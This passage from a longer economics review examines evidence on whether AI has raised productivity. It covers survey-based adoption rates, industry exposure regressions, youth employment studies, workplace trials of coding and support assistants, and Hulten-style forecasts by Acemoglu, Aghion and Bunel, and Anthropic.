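| Aldasoro and colleagues | European firms | Big data analytics and AI | 24% of small firms, 45% of large |
| Yu and colleagues | S&P 500 companies, 2025 | In production or deeply integrated | 21% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Active use | 69% |
| European Central Bank, in The Brussels Times | Eurozone workers, 2026 | Use by the worker | 52% |

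Most of the six-month doubling in the two Census Bureau figures for American adoption probably came from a change in the survey question in November 2025. The bureau had asked whether firms used AI in producing goods and services, and it now asks about any business function, which includes tasks such as marketing and accounts. Under the old wording, adoption had risen by 4 percentage points in a year, and at that pace it would have reached about 12 percent by April 2026. Using these figures to explain faster productivity growth in 2026 would therefore probably overstate AI's contribution.

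American and Canadian firms appear to use AI at almost the same rate, but the Canadian survey question resembles the old American one. With comparable wording, the Canadian rate would probably have been higher than the American rate.

Firm size also affects the measured adoption rate. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 500 each. If 10 percent of the small firms and 60 percent of the large ones use AI, then 15 percent of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 56 percent of all workers. If only a quarter of those firms' workers use AI, 14 percent of all workers do. All three figures are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline as the adoption rate. Syverson weights adoption by employment when comparing sectors, which is sensible for studying national productivity because large firms contribute more to it.

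Firm size explains only part of the difference between the Census Bureau's estimate that 19.8 percent of firms use AI and Yotzov and colleagues' estimate of 69 percent. Even among American firms with at least 250 employees, the bureau found that 35.3 percent used AI in March 2026. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey may have counted any use, including their own. More than two thirds of them used AI regularly, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week.

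### Richer countries and AI use

Countries that use AI more also tend to be richer, but AI did not necessarily make them richer. Sweden, for example, was richer than Romania long before either had AI. In Aldasoro and colleagues' data, as summarised by aleximas, 36 percent of firms use AI in financially developed countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands, compared with 28 percent in Romania and Bulgaria.

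Treating the correlation between national income and AI adoption as causal leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose one country has an income of $60,000 per person and an adoption rate of 40 percent, while another has an income of $30,000 and a rate of 20 percent. If AI adoption caused the whole income gap, the poorer country could double its income by raising its adoption rate to 40 percent.

Correlations between AI use and economic growth are no more reliable. Poorer members of the European Union have often grown faster than richer ones as they catch up, so AI use could appear to slow growth. Among rich countries, it can instead appear to raise growth. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that productivity grew by 89 percent in the United States and 30 percent in Europe from 1995 to 2025. ChatGPT was available for only the last three of those 30 years. If Americans use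 AI more than Europeans, AI use would correlate strongly with long-run productivity growth, even though AI could not have caused that correlation.

Some factors that encourage AI adoption can also raise productivity on their own. *Artificial intelligence what drives adoption in EU countries* found more AI adoption where workers had better computer skills, firms were better organised and governments supported innovation. It found less where rules limited competition among important suppliers or made it harder for firms to adjust their workforce. Each of these factors could confound comparisons between countries.

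In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) tries to account for some of these differences. The study, which the European chambers of commerce published in October 2026, finds that AI adoption and labour productivity rose together in Europe between 2021 and 2025. The link was strongest for image recognition and the automation of business processes. The study uses a fixed-effects regression, a method that removes lasting differences between the places it compares. Applied to countries, this method compares Romania's productivity when its AI use was higher than usual with Romania's productivity at other times, rather than with Sweden's.

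This improves on a simple correlation, but it doesn't account for other causes that changed during those five years. The European Union's pandemic recovery fund, for example, gave some countries far more money than others relative to the size of their economies, and required them to spend at least a fifth of it on digital projects. The digital spending could have increased AI adoption while the rest raised productivity in other ways. Countries also differed in how quickly they recovered from the pandemic and how badly high energy prices hurt them.

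Researchers who look at many kinds of AI and single out those with the strongest links also risk mistaking chance for a real effect. If a researcher tests ten uses of AI that have no effect on productivity, and the tests are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The study's title implies an effect, but its abstract describes only a relationship. The less careful foreword calls the association encouraging and says that countries need skills, investment and organisational change to turn adoption into "measurable gains". Those factors could have produced the association even if AI had contributed nothing.

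Stronger evidence would have to come from an event that changed access to AI in one country and little else. Italy came close in April 2023, when its data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks. But the block was too short, and too few people were using ChatGPT at work, for any effect to show up in Italy's national productivity figures.

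## Comparing industries and occupations by their exposure to AI

If AI is speeding up American productivity growth, the effect should be largest where AI can do the most work, so productivity should have improved more in software publishing and accounting than in construction and hotels. Economists test this by ranking industries or occupations by their exposure to AI and checking whether the most exposed ones changed the most, much as Stiroh did with computers. This approach avoids some of the selection bias in comparisons between firms, because exposure depends mainly on the kind of work an industry does and less on what its managers decide.

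### The exposure regression

Researchers fit a line through the data, with one point for each industry:

change in productivity growth = α + β × exposure + other influences

The slope, β, is how much more productivity growth rises with each additional point of exposure. The intercept, α, is the change in productivity growth for an industry with no exposure. Suppose AI could do 40 percent of the work in publishing and 10 percent in construction, and productivity growth rose by 1.5 points in publishing and 0.3 points in construction. Then β is (1.5 − 0.3) ÷ (40 − 10) = 0.04, and α is 0.3 − 0.04 × 10 = −0.1.

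β measures an effect of AI only if exposed and unexposed industries would otherwise have moved alike. That is doubtful for the years since 2020. A review by the think tank Brookings points out that AI exposure may go along with over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, exposure to tariffs or reliance on immigrant workers. The review is about employment, but any of these could affect productivity as well, and the regression would then credit AI with the result.

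Researchers who use exposure scores also assume that more exposed industries use AI more. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on the share of work AI could do but low on actual use. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) matched a survey of Danish firms' AI use to monthly wage records. Highly exposed industries had lost jobs, but only about a quarter of the loss came from firms adopting AI. A researcher with only the exposure scores might have attributed the whole loss to AI. That share could understate AI's effect if adopters took customers from other firms, which then also cut staff.

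Surveys of actual AI use avoid this problem but are again open to reverse causation. With any measure, researchers also have to assume that AI in one industry does not affect productivity in another.

### Evidence from American industries

Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, ran such a comparison at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. They combined quarterly productivity data for each industry with the Census Bureau's survey of AI use. From late 2023 to mid-2025, the line that best fitted the data was

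productivity growth = 0.80 + 0.20 × percentage of firms using AI

An industry where 20 percent of firms used AI tended to grow about 2 percentage points a year faster than one where 10 percent did. Differences in adoption accounted for 19 percent of the variation in growth between industries (R² = 0.19). Çakır Melek and Miller call the link suggestive, because causation could run both ways and other factors may vary with adoption.

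A larger problem is that this comparison uses how fast industries grew, not how much they sped up. An industry that grew by 4 percent a year both before and after ChatGPT still tilts the line upwards if it now uses a lot of AI.

Soto and colleagues rated information, finance, and professional and business services as highly exposed to AI. They put manufacturing, wholesale and retail trade, and education and health in a middle group, and rated construction, utilities, transport, and leisure and hospitality as least exposed. Productivity appears to grow faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends in the three groups have been fairly consistent over time. If growth rose from 3.0 to 3.5 percent in the high group and from 0.5 to 1.0 percent in the low group, the exposed industries would still be growing much faster, but the difference-in-differences estimate would be zero. A widening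 gap would be better evidence of an AI effect, although Soto and colleagues warn that exposed industries may have been on a different path anyway. CSIS also found no link between its exposure measures and accelerating productivity.

#### Contributions to the national total

Çakır Melek and Miller also looked at which industries produced the national acceleration. An industry's contribution to national productivity growth is roughly its own growth multiplied by its share of the economy. When they compared adoption with the change in contributions since 2010–2019, the link almost disappeared, with an R² of 0.03. Ten extra points of adoption were associated with a rise of only 0.04 percentage points in an industry's contribution. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers report using AI less.

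They conclude that AI seems to be associated with gains within industries but has not yet spread far enough to matter much nationally. The two results do not establish this, because the second comparison, unlike the first, accounts for an industry's size and measures a change instead of a growth rate. If the industries that use AI heavily had always grown fast, the link would fade in the second comparison for that reason alone. Comparing adoption with the change in each industry's own growth rate would help separate the two explanations.

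Comparing industries by their contributions to growth can also hide a real effect of AI. Suppose AI raises growth by 1 percentage point in two industries that use it equally, but one makes up 10 percent of the economy and the other 2 percent. Their contributions rise by 0.10 and 0.02 points. Adoption cannot explain this difference, which comes entirely from the industries' sizes.

About 36 percent of the economy accounts for all net productivity growth since 2022. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked detailed industries from the lowest contribution to the highest and added up the contributions. The running total did not turn positive until they had included about 64 percent of the economy. Growth before the pandemic was more evenly spread. The top four contributors since 2022 were retail, information, real estate, and professional, scientific and technical services, and they had also led before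 the pandemic.

Some of these gains fit an AI explanation better than others. Within information and professional services, the gains came mostly from data processing and hosting, publishing, computer systems design and miscellaneous professional services. These industries use a lot of AI, but several also sell computing or help others install it, so strong demand could have raised their output per hour. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the apparent benefit of computers largely vanished when they excluded the industries that made them. The same test would be useful here. Mining, which is among the sectors that use AI least, also went from a small or negative contribution to a meaningful positive one.

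#### Retail

Syverson made a similar comparison of broad sectors. He compared the change in each sector's contribution from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025 with its employment-weighted share of firms using AI in 2025. Sectors that used more AI had larger increases, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

Retail weakens the correlation considerably because it uses little AI but had a large acceleration. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. With so few sectors, a single one can easily change the correlation this much. Suppose four sectors have adoption rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, and their contributions rise by 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 points. The correlation is 1. Adding a fifth sector with 10 percent adoption and a rise of 0.08 points cuts it to 0.47.

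Syverson admits that leaving retail out is statistically risky. Excluding it would be reasonable if retailers had sped up for a reason unrelated to AI, such as the growth of online shopping. But then researchers should look just as hard for other reasons why the information sector sped up, because removing only the sector that doesn't fit would make almost any theory look better. About half of Syverson's later period came before ChatGPT, so even a strong link would partly reflect the pandemic.

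### Why the slope does not give a national effect

Even a perfect estimate of β would not show how much AI had raised national productivity. The slope measures how much more the exposed industries gained than the others. Anything AI did to all industries equally ends up in the intercept, along with the recovery from the pandemic and every other common influence. Economists call this the missing-intercept problem. If the effect of AI follows a straight line,

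national effect = effect on an industry with no exposure + β × average exposure

A comparison between industries can estimate β, but not AI's effect on an industry with no exposure. People who multiply β by average exposure to estimate the national effect assume this effect is zero.

Suppose an economy has two industries of equal size, one with 60 percent exposure and one with 20 percent, so average exposure is 40 percent. The table shows how AI changes productivity growth, in percentage points, in two imaginary cases.

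| Case | Exposed industry | Less exposed industry | β | β × average exposure | True national effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI draws investment away from the less exposed industry | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0.05 | +2.0 | 0 |
| AI helps both industries equally | +0.7 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | +0.7 |

If software companies buy so many servers that interest rates rise and builders put off replacing their machines, capital per hour grows faster in software and more slowly in building. Researchers would find faster productivity growth in the industries more exposed to AI and report a strong effect, even though national productivity grows no faster than before. If AI instead improves something that every industry buys, such as parcel delivery, researchers would find no link between exposure and productivity growth, although AI could account for the entire acceleration in American productivity.

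In the Kansas City data, multiplying adoption by the slope greatly overstates AI's contribution. Average adoption was about 6 percent in the middle of the period, according to the Census Bureau's survey. Multiplying this by the slope of 0.20 gives 1.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year. In the same data, productivity growth rose by 1.3 points, from 1.2 to 2.5 percent a year. By this calculation, AI would account for nearly the whole acceleration, but Çakır Melek and Miller found that adoption explained very little of it.

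Economists can estimate the intercept with a model of how workers, investment and spending move between industries. The estimate then depends on the model as well as the data. For instance, a model in which builders can borrow as cheaply as before rules out the first case in the table.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known exposure study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), is about jobs rather than productivity. It uses payroll records from ADP, whose client firms employ over 26 million American workers. The study follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, and divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

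The study first appeared in August 2025, and a new version a year later extended the data to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025, this shortfall was 15 percent.

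Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, which counts against explanations that would affect everyone in an occupation, such as weak demand for software. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The shortfall also depended on how people used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps them. Among young workers, one standard deviation more automation was associated with roughly 10 percent lower employment growth, while using AI to help people with their tasks had no such association.

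Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the new version.

#### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, object that the decline came too early for AI to have caused it. Almost half of it had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. They attribute the decline to higher interest rates. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), the Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023.

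Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity hardly changes their estimate, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the control is imperfect because it comes from data before 2020, mostly reflects industries that produce goods, and does not distinguish young workers from older ones.

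In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 once they control for changes in each firm's total employment. They accept that other factors probably caused at least some of the earlier fall. A later start is also more plausible if AI caused the decline, because firms were slow to adopt it at first.

#### Technology companies

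Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and a tax change in 2022 made software development more expensive. Either could have reduced the number of junior programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore excluded computer occupations from their analysis, and the estimate was essentially unchanged. Excluding technology firms made it only slightly smaller.

Because firms in other industries may also have over-hired, the researchers compared occupations within the same firm. In the 2026 version, employment of young workers fell by about 7 percent in the most exposed group and 11 percent in the second most exposed, relative to the least exposed. But these estimates are fragile. In 2025, the researchers reported a fall of about 11 percent for the most exposed group. Applying the 2025 rules for choosing firms to the improved data gives a fall of about 5 percent,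 which could be due to chance.

#### Trends from before ChatGPT

Exposed occupations had been declining relative to others since 2020. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed and then fell, which could have been a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gain had disappeared by November 2022 and that relative employment then fell another 17 points, which a return to normal would not explain.

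The reply shows that the pandemic boom cannot explain the whole decline, but not that AI explains the rest. The gap closed by about 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or a little over 5 points a year. Since then, the exposed occupations have fallen behind by a little under 5 points a year. The decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived, so the case for AI depends on the assumption that the decline would otherwise have stopped around then.

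#### Education and remote work

The estimate is most sensitive to education. The table compares the most and least exposed groups among workers aged 22 to 25, using firms that appear in the data from 2018.

| What the researchers control for | Employment gap, November 2022 to June 2026 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
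| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and with all three controls it is no longer statistically significant. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, which would make employers reluctant to hire them regardless of AI. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without this control as a range, though the data are not enough to determine where in that range the true effect lies.

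Using online career profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to their payroll records, remote work made less difference and the link with AI remained. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data.

#### Other American data

Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed in ADP's payroll sample. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the relative decline was only 2 points and could have been zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the bureau changed how it weights the survey.

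*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) supports the payroll study's main pattern with government employment records. In the most exposed combinations of industry and state, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. But hiring dropped immediately, which makes AI a less likely cause of the first part of the drop.

Unemployment data look less worrying. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that in the summer of 2026 recent graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed.

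A general shortage of openings could also explain why young people struggle. The St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, where firms keep their staff but create few vacancies, so new entrants suffer first. Slok holds the same view, according to Lichtenberg's *‘It’s not going away’* (2026). A general slowdown alone would not obviously hurt exposed occupations more than others. It might if those occupations recruit more of their staff straight from university, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree.

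### Fewer junior jobs and national productivity

The missing junior jobs are evidence that AI has made firms more productive only if output did not fall correspondingly. Employment data alone cannot show whether it did.

Output per hour may rise because the remaining workers are more experienced. Suppose a firm has 10 junior workers who each produce $40 an hour and 90 senior workers who each produce $80, for an average of $76. If it employs only 5 juniors, the average rises to almost $78, or by 2.5 percent, although no worker has become more productive. If the other 5 juniors take jobs in which they produce $30 an hour, average output across all 100 people falls to $75.50, so national productivity falls even though the firm's has risen.

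The missing intercept also matters for jobs. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and 5 move from the exposed occupations to the unexposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations is now 9.5 percent lower than in the others, at 95 versus 105, but total employment is still 200. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also caution that young people may have found work at firms outside the ADP sample, and they advise against applying their figures to the whole economy. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, conclude from a similar link among young workers that AI has only slightly affected national unemployment.

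These young workers are also too few to have moved national productivity very much. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. A 19 percent shortfall among that 57 percent is about 1 percent of all jobs. If AI had replaced all the output of the missing workers, and none of them had found other work, output per worker would have risen by about 1 percent in three and a half years, or 0.3 percentage points a year. That would be a sizeable share of the 0.7-point acceleration, but the estimate assumes that AI caused the whole shortfall and that the national shortfall is as large as the one in the payroll data.

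Productivity can grow without reducing employment. Syverson points out that higher productivity lowers costs and prices, so customers buy more, and firms may need as many workers as before. AI could therefore raise productivity in an occupation where junior employment is growing.

A lack of junior jobs could reduce productivity later. Soto and colleagues warn that young people who miss entry-level work also miss what they would have learned from it, which could leave firms short of experienced staff in the 2030s.

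## From experiments on tasks to a national total

Comparing industries can show where AI has helped most, but not how much it has helped in total. To estimate the total, some economists measure how much AI saves on particular tasks, estimate how much of the economy consists of such tasks, and multiply. The measurements come from workplace studies in which chance or a rollout schedule determines who gets AI first, so they are less prone to selection bias than comparisons between firms, but the multiplication is much harder to defend.

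### The early trials

The best-known workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer support agents working for a large software company, which gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, monitored each chat and suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average.

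Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, about 30 percent. With AI, agents with two months of experience did as well as agents with more than six months who worked without it. The most skilled agents sped up only slightly, and the quality of their conversations fell a little. The company did not randomize the order in which agents got the tool, so the estimate would be wrong if managers gave it first to agents who were already improving faster. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, also found that support agents responded faster with AI, even in later parts of the chat when the assistant was no longer active.

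Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer randomly chose which of their software developers would get GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, and which would have to wait. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined the results for 4,867 developers. Those who used Copilot completed 26 percent more pull requests (pieces of code submitted for inclusion in a larger program) a week. The standard error was 10.3 percent, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 46 percent.

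The 26 percent gain applies only to developers who used Copilot because their employer offered it, and many ignored the offer. Two weeks into Microsoft's trial, 8.5 percent of those with access had signed up, and two reminder emails months later raised the share to 42.5 percent. If an offer raises use by 40 percentage points and use raises output by 26 percent, the offer raises average output by only about 10 percent (0.4 × 26).

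METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found the opposite among experienced programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

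These results may be consistent. METR's developers knew their projects very well, and the customer-support study also found little benefit for the most skilled. But all three results come from old tools. Cui and colleagues studied the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, and METR's developers mostly used models that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

### Trials and agents since 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time METR (2026) found some evidence of a speed-up. AI cut task time by an estimated 18 percent among ten developers from the first trial and by an estimated 4 percent among 47 new recruits. Neither result is statistically significant, since the confidence intervals for the change in task time run from −38 to +9 percent and from −15 to +9 percent.

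METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten tasks and does not affect the other six. If the developer holds back those four, the trial will show no effect. METR (2026) concluded in a progress report that newer models do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

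Company records avoid the problem of refusals but lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12 percent when the developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level.

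Early adopters submitted far more pull requests than other developers even before they used AI. That head start does not distort the difference-in-differences estimates, but the estimates would be too high if developers took up AI just as they became busier. The firm put no limits on AI use, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. In open-source projects, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found worthwhile speed gains from coding agents only where developers had not already been using AI, while the code became more complex whether or not they had.

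Better models do not necessarily lead to more finished work. In June 2026 an American export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to a weaker model. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 of them with 8,908 developers who used the weaker model but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

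However, that share had little room to rise, because over 90 percent of pull requests were accepted anyway. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had accepted 95 percent of the pull requests themselves. A stronger model might let people attempt harder work without changing the share. The comparison is also between two models, so it does not show how much either helps compared with no AI.

### Self-reported gains

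METR's first trial is a rare check on self-reports, because the same developers estimated their time savings and recorded their hours. They thought AI had saved them time, but their recorded hours showed that it had slowed them down, a gap of about 40 percentage points.

Other technical workers report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them early in the year, and the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Respondents put the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial measured a slowdown in the same period. The survey respondents and trial participants were mostly different people doing different work, and only about 2 percent of those METR emailed replied to the survey, so the comparison cannot show how much respondents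 exaggerated.

Speed can rise more than value because people change what they do. METR (2026) gives the example of a programmer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. If AI halves the time per pull request and the programmer still splits the day evenly, the output becomes four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a 33 percent gain in speed. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a 50 percent gain. Under simple assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two.

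People who consider everything they now do with AI will tend to report a larger speedup. Some of that work may be worth little, such as an elaborate chart that no one would have made by hand. For this reason, when METR (2026) estimated that seven of its staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code, it treated those figures as an upper limit on the productivity gain.

Executives report much smaller effects. Nine in ten of those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity. Yotzov and colleagues first published this share as "over 80%", perhaps because they then counted only firms that had seen no effect on either productivity or employment. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) puts the average productivity gain over three years at 0.29 percent, or about 0.1 percentage points a year.

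Correcting the executives' answers by METR's 40 points would be wrong, because the developers were judging tasks they had just done themselves, while the executives were judging sales per employee across a whole firm. If executives share the developers' optimism, the true effect is smaller than 0.29 percent. But executives may also miss gains that employees keep to themselves, or that reach customers as lower prices and so never show up in sales. The survey ended in January 2026, so it captures little of the later growth in agent use.

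In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 finance chiefs how much AI had raised labour productivity in 2025, and the answers averaged 1.8 percent. The same executives' estimates of AI's effects on revenue and staff numbers implied much smaller gains of about 0.8 percent in high-skill services such as finance, and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue has yet to catch up with real improvements. The METR trial suggests another explanation, that people overestimate how much AI helps when asked directly.

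### Danish pay and hours

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours, which do not depend on anyone's impression of AI. The workers were in 11 occupations with high AI exposure, including accounting, programming and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar workers who did not use chatbots. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for daily users and for those who reported large benefits.

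AI could still have raised output. Among chatbot users, 85 percent said they put the time they saved into other tasks. Someone who saves one hour in a 37-hour week and fills it with other work has the same recorded hours and probably the same pay, but may produce nearly 3 percent more. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check whether output rose because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022.

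A 2 percent limit is also less strict for a country than for a worker. An effect of 2 percent over two years would add a percentage point a year to growth in these occupations, which is more than the whole American acceleration. If those occupations accounted for a fifth of national output, the effect would still add 0.2 points a year to national growth.

The Danish data are more informative about jobs. As in America, employment of young workers fell in occupations exposed to AI, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is evidence against the simpler idea that employers replaced junior staff with chatbots, although AI could still be responsible if it let adopters take business from their competitors. The records end in December 2024, so they can't be used to assess newer agents.

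### Hulten's theorem

To turn savings on tasks into a national figure, economists rely on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For AI, it becomes

national TFP gain ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose a country spends $5 of every $100 of GDP on translation, and AI lets it produce the same translations for 20 percent less. This frees $1 worth of labour and equipment for other uses, so TFP rises by 0.05 × 20 = 1 percent. The formula assumes that the freed workers and machines are as productive in their new uses as in their old ones, and that the saving is fairly small. The gain is a one-off rise in the level of productivity, which economists spread over the years adoption takes.

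#### Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel

Daron Acemoglu of MIT used this formula in 2024 to forecast AI's effect over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his inputs. Tasks exposed to AI make up 20 percent of GDP, and using AI is profitable for 23 percent of them, so AI affects 0.20 × 23 = 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on those tasks. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of their value, so their total cost falls by 0.535 × 27 = 14.4 percent. The national gain is therefore 0.046 × 14.4 = 0.66 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

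Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used different numbers in the same formula and got 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8 percent, or 0.68 points a year. The table also includes three scenarios for 2030 from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). The paper defines some inputs slightly differently, with savings in logarithms and a labour share that covers the whole economy.

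| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of economy | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
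| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Acemoglu's forecast of the ten-year gain rises about tenfold when his inputs are replaced in turn with Aghion and Bunel's. Raising the share of tasks exposed to AI from 20 to 60 percent lifts the gain from 0.66 to 2.0 percent. Assuming that AI is profitable for half of those tasks then lifts it to 4.3 percent, the larger cost saving raises it to 6.4 percent, and the higher labour share brings it to 6.8 percent. Most of the gap therefore comes from different assumptions about how much of the economy will use AI, which no trial of customer-support agents or programmers can measure. Workplace trials help to estimate only the cost saving, for which the two forecasts differ by a factor of just 1.5.

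Aghion and Bunel give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, as Baslandze and colleagues note, so Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range. Aghion and Bunel's central figure of 0.68 is not evidence that AI caused the recent acceleration in American productivity, even though the two numbers are almost the same. The 0.68 is a forecast of TFP growth over a decade of spreading adoption, while the acceleration is in labour productivity and began before ChatGPT.

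#### Anthropic's estimates

Anthropic's earlier estimate was much higher, mainly because it assumed far larger savings per task. As METR describes it, two of the company's researchers, Tamkin and McCrory, found in 2025 that people regularly used Claude for about 11 percent of work tasks, weighted by wages. They then had a language model judge from chat transcripts how long each task would have taken without Claude. On average, Claude cut the time by 80 percent, which makes a worker five times as fast. A saving this large needs a version of the formula with a natural logarithm:

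0.11 × ln 5 = 0.177

That is a gain of about 18 percent, or 1.8 percentage points a year if it takes ten years. The calculation leaves out labour's share of costs. This is reasonable for labour productivity if investment keeps pace with output, but it would overstate TFP. Anthropic later lowered its estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a year to allow for tasks on which Claude fails, a cut of between a third and just under half.

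METR thinks the 80 percent saving is too high for this purpose. People bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and the calculation applies the saving on those tasks to all work in the same category. A translator might have Claude translate routine letters in a fifth of the time but still translate legal contracts without it. Both count as translation, so the estimate applies the 80 percent saving to the contracts too.

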